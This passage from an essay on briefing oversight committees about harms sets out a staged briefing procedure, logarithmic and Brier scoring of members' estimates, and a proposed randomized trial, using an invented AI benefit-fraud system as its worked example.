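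2. **Staff present the reference value, its range and a comparison.** Toma and Bell's officials were more sensitive to a program's impact when they saw two versions side by side. Numbers come before the witness so that members know from the start how much of the problem one case represents. They may also dampen an overreaction to that case, as statistics dampened giving to Rokia.
3. **A witness speaks, after the chair has explained how typical the case is.** The witness can show members how the harm happens and what it is like. A case that fits the figure may also help them remember it. Cruz's politicians met the story first and the percentage second, and the story won.
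4. **Staff present a scenario with the probability of each branch.** A briefer can skip this step if the witness has covered the harm well. The probabilities are essential, because feeling close to a risk, as Ashkinaze and colleagues' writers did, is not the same as judging it accurately.
5. **Members privately write down new estimates before any discussion.** Anyone whose estimate has changed a great deal adds a sentence explaining why. "I had misread the rate" is a good reason, while "I keep thinking about his sister" is not a reason to change a frequency.
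6. **Each member receives a card with the figure, its range and the comparison, and rereads it just before voting.** Graeber and colleagues' participants lost most of a statistic's effect overnight, and a vote may be a month away.

If a witness writes the invitation, as suggested earlier, members should send in their estimates before they receive it. Otherwise, the "before" figures will already include the effect of the witness's story.

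### Scoring the estimates

Suppose a government uses an AI system to look for fraud in benefit claims. An audit finds that it wrongly stops the payments of 150 in every 100,000 claimants a year. With two million claimants, that is 3,000 people. Members of a committee write down their estimates, and the median is 20 per 100,000. Half the members then hear only a mother whose payments stopped for four months, while the other half get the full briefing. (All these figures are invented, and both halves start with the same median.)

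A simple way to score an estimate is the logarithm of its ratio to the reference value:

score = log₁₀(estimate ÷ reference value)

| | Median estimate per 100,000 | People affected, if it were right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 400 | −0.88 |
| After testimony alone | 1,500 | 30,000 | +1.00 |
| After the full briefing | 120 | 2,400 | −0.10 |

A score of zero means an estimate is right, a negative score means it is too low, and a positive score means it is too high. The members who heard only the testimony went from estimates 7.5 times too low to estimates ten times too high, so they became much more concerned but slightly less accurate. Those who got the full briefing ended up with estimates only 20% too low.

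Subtracting the reference value from the estimate would be simpler, but it treats overestimates and underestimates unequally. An estimate can't be more than 150 too low, because it can't go below zero, but there is hardly any limit on how much too high it can be. With logarithms, an estimate of a tenth of the reference value is as bad as one of ten times the reference value. The method can't handle an estimate of zero, so staff should decide beforehand to treat it as some small number, such as 1 in 100,000.

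A median can also hide a divided committee. Suppose five members answer 10, 60, 120, 300 and 2,000 after a briefing. Their median is 120, which scores −0.10, but hardly anyone is close. To see this, staff can score each member separately, drop the minus signs and take the average:

(1.18 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 1.12) ÷ 5 = 0.62

The average of 0.62 means the typical member is wrong by a factor of about four, because 10^0.62 ≈ 4.2. This average is the better measure of whether a briefing worked, while the median's sign shows whether the committee tends to estimate too high or too low.

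Staff still can't rank estimates that fall inside the reference value's range. If the audit gives a range of 75 to 300, these are all the estimates that score between −0.30 and +0.30.

The example has a more serious weakness as evidence about formats. The members who got the full briefing did better because they had read the correct answer, and those who heard only the mother had not. The comparison shows that leaving out the number is a bad idea, but it can't show whether the witness, the scenario or the order of the steps added anything. A test of that would have to give everyone the number.

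### A trial for oversight bodies

A randomized trial could give every member the same reference value and vary only what comes with it.

| Arm | What members get for each harm |
|---|---|
| Figure | Reference value, range and comparison |
| Figure and testimony | The same, with a victim's checked account |
| Figure and scenario | The same, with a scenario and its probabilities |
| Full briefing | All of these, in the order above |

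Researchers could add a fifth arm with testimony alone, since some real hearings offer little else. They should use harms that an audit or a court has already measured, so that they can score participants' judgments against a sound figure.

**Outcomes.** If researchers asked for an estimate straight after the briefing, most members would simply copy the printed figure. The main outcome should therefore be the average size of the error, without minus signs, when members answer from memory two weeks later. Researchers should also ask questions whose answers are not in the papers but follow from them, such as how many people the fraud system would harm in a district with 40,000 claimants. (At 150 per 100,000, the answer is 60.)

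Members could also divide an imaginary budget among several harms, to show how much weight they give each harm as well as what they believe about it. A member may remember the 3,000 claimants correctly and still give most of the money to a harm with 30 victims and a memorable witness. The allocations would show this if the harms were equally severe and cost the same to prevent. A random half of the members could reread their cards before dividing the money, which would test the last step of the procedure.

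For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company will report more than 100 injuries next year, researchers can use the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. A member who says 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no. Answering 50% always scores 0.25, so a member whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by giving that answer every time.

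Researchers could also track what members do afterward. The registration for *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use* describes surveying policymakers three times and measuring how much they use research in legislation. *How Research Affects Policy* examines whether political leaders implement what they learn. These outcomes matter, but votes are a poor measure of how well calibrated members' judgments are.

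**The small number of members.** A committee of twelve is far too small for an ordinary two-arm trial, just as it was too small for a test of abstract thinking. A field experiment by Adam Zelizer, described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, suggests a way around this. He met with about 75 members of a southern US state legislature and briefed each of them on four bills picked at random from a set of 16. That gives about 1,200 combinations of legislator and bill, 300 of them with a briefing, so the bills each legislator was briefed on can be compared with the others.

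An oversight trial could do the same with harms. If each of 12 members judges eight harms, two in each arm, there are 96 judgments, or 24 per arm. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 once researchers have allowed for differences between members and between harms. The smallest difference between two arms that the trial would detect 80% of the time is then about:

2.8 × 0.5 × √(1/24 + 1/24) ≈ 0.40

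That corresponds to a factor of 2.5 in the size of the typical error. With one committee, the study could detect only a very large benefit, such as cutting the typical error from a factor of ten to a factor of four. Ten committees would provide 240 judgments per arm and lower the smallest detectable difference to about 0.13, or a factor of 1.3. It would be easiest to find that many members in local councils, though councils may differ from a national regulator.

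This design works only if members get their material separately. When a witness speaks to the whole committee, everybody is in the testimony arm, so researchers would have to use recordings that each member watches alone. A recording may have less effect than a person in the room. Researchers could instead assign whole hearings at random. This is more realistic but needs many more committees, because all the members at one hearing hear the same witness, good or bad. Members will also talk to one another during the two weeks, which would make the formats' effects look more similar than they are.

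Giving some members less information before a real vote would be hard to justify. Researchers can avoid this by using harms that are not on the agenda, or by giving everyone the full briefing after collecting the last answers.

### Whether legislators need motivation more than accuracy

An experienced campaigner might object that all this solves the wrong problem. In the Robodebt and Post Office scandals, ministers had the facts, or could easily have read them, long before they acted. On this view, a legislator who overestimates a harm tenfold and acts does more good than one who has the right figure and does nothing.

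Some research supports the objection. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people. Learning about the Inflation Reduction Act, a US climate law, did not make them more active, but watching a short fictional story about the campaigning behind it increased their searches for information about climate marches by 54% and their donations to lobbying organizations by 19%. In Ethiopia, officials who made smaller errors did not clearly deliver better local services.

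But stories do not motivate people reliably. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 parents read either a factual climate report or a letter that AI had written in the voice of someone in the future, in some cases their own child. The letters raised support for climate policies and willingness to donate no more than the report did. Page and colleagues' story also showed people that campaigning could work, and it greatly strengthened their belief that government responds to citizens. This message may explain the story's success more than its vividness does. A legislator already has the power to act, so a story of this kind might motivate her less.

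Legislators can also be motivated to act without knowing what to do. The Dutch finance ministry was motivated and still compensated the wrong parents. Suppose the committee in the example believes that the fraud system wrongly stops payments to 30,000 people when the true number is 3,000. It might shut the system down and go back to manual checks, which could produce more mistakes than the software did. If it believed the number was 400, it might leave the system alone. With an estimate near 3,000, it could compare the harm with the cost of having an official review every stopped payment.

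The objection is strongest for a harm that no committee has agreed to discuss. An accurate figure has no effect if nobody reads the report, so if it takes a victim's letter to get a hearing scheduled, a briefer should use one. Once committee members are choosing between a ban, a warning and a review, their estimates affect the outcome much more. By then, victims' groups and companies will usually both be trying to motivate them, and the briefer may be the only person present whose job is to give them an accurate figure.
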